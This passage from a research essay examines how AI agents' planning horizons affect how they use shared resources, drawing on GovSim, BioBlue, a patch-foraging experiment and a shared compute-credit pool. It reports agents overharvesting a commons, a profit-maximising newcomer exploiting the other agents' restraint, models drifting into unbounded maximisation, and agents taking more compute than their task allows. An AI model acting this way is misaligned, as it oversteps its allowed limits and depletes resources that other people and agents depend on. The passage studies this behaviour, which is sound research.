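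In the four models that kept the resource going all year in more than 10% of runs, agents also overused it 22% more when they couldn't talk to each other. When they could talk, they mostly negotiated, and they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable harvest. The households in the energy study couldn't talk to each other.

These agreements were fragile. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish sustainable habits before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the newcomer took a large first harvest and the others then persuaded it to take less.

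More recent work shows that agents can do better without talking if they reason about the situation differently. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that copies of one model have trouble coordinating because they think alike. A copy that tries to predict the others mostly reproduces its own reasoning, so they all make the same choice. In the paper's method, each agent works out from the shared situation how the group should divide the task, then takes the part that matches its assigned role. In GovSim, agents using this method had a total harvest of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another. Both kinds of agent had the same information, so the gain did not come from a longer horizon.

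Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reviewed other recent studies and concluded that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably lead to cooperation, which agrees with their own finding that high effort clearly helped only Gemini. Yuan and colleagues' result suggests that what agents reason about may matter more than how long they reason.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models one at a time, so they didn't have to share resources. The tasks were simple but long-running. In one, the model had to use a renewable resource sustainably. In others, it had to keep one or more quantities near a target or balance several goals with diminishing returns. Across these tasks, models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly understood their goals, but then drifted into maximizing a single quantity without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that confusion alone doesn't explain this,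 because the failures consistently resemble those of an agent that pursues one goal at the expense of everything else.

Neither a short nor a long horizon explains this kind of failure very well. A model with a short horizon should overuse the resource from the start, and one with a long horizon should keep conserving it. A model that begins well and then drifts may have lost track of its original goal. If so, a longer task would give it more time to go wrong, whatever its horizon.

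### An experiment that varied the horizon

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) varied the discount factor and measured how far agents depleted a resource. Their agents moved between two patches in a simulated world. Each step an agent spent in a patch yielded about 1% less reward than the step before. The other patch was full again by the time the agent reached it, but the agent earned no reward on the way.

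An agent that doesn't discount future rewards should leave a patch when the reward there falls below its average for the whole environment, including travel. An impatient agent should stay longer, because the next patch's rewards are delayed. The researchers trained three agents at each of four discount factors (γ). Agents with γ closer to 1 left earlier, closer to the ideal time for a patient agent. Raising γ by 0.001 shortened the average stay by almost three steps.

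On average, the agents left a patch after about 122 steps, when it was yielding 30% of its initial reward. A patient agent would ideally have left about 16 steps earlier, when the yield was 35%. Accounting for each agent's discount factor almost eliminated this difference, so the agents had learned to act much as the theory predicts.

More impatient agents left less behind in each patch, but they also moved on less often and collected less reward overall than they could have. Travelling to a new patch works like a start-up cost, since the agent gives up reward now to reach a richer patch later. This small experiment therefore gives reason to expect that impatient agents will deplete the resources within reach but make less effort to reach others.

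The patch experiment can't show whether an impatient agent would destroy a resource it depends on. Each patch refilled as soon as the agent entered the other one, so overuse had no lasting consequences. The agents also had no competitors. Testing agents with different discount factors, each as the only user of an energy reserve, would show more directly whether short horizons cause lasting depletion.

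### Computing power

AI agents already share computing power. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organization whose agents draw on a fixed daily pool of credits for using online services. Each agent may use credits sensibly for its own task, yet together they can run out. An agent that holds back may also leave more for agents that don't, much as the newcomer in GovSim took advantage of the others' restraint.

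Because the pool refills each morning, agents that use all their credits by noon lose only an afternoon's work. Planning beyond the end of the day therefore gives an agent no extra reason to save credits. If unspent credits carried over and earned extra ones, or if the organization responded to heavy use by cutting later allowances, the pool would behave more like the energy reserve, and an agent with a horizon of several days would have a reason to use less today.

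If an agent took more computing power than its task allowed, that would not by itself reveal its horizon. An agent with an hour left might use every available machine because it has no reason to save any, while one with a horizon of years might take the same machines to build up its capacity. Another might misjudge how much the task needed, or request everything it could use without considering the limit, as Grok's households seemed to do.

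To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to give otherwise identical agents the same task and allowance and vary only how far ahead outcomes count. They would need to record how much each agent took at every step and in total, and how much it left. They would also have to run each version alone and alongside copies of itself, because in the energy study's calculations a horizon of ten rounds was long enough for a single planner but too short for four self-interested users.
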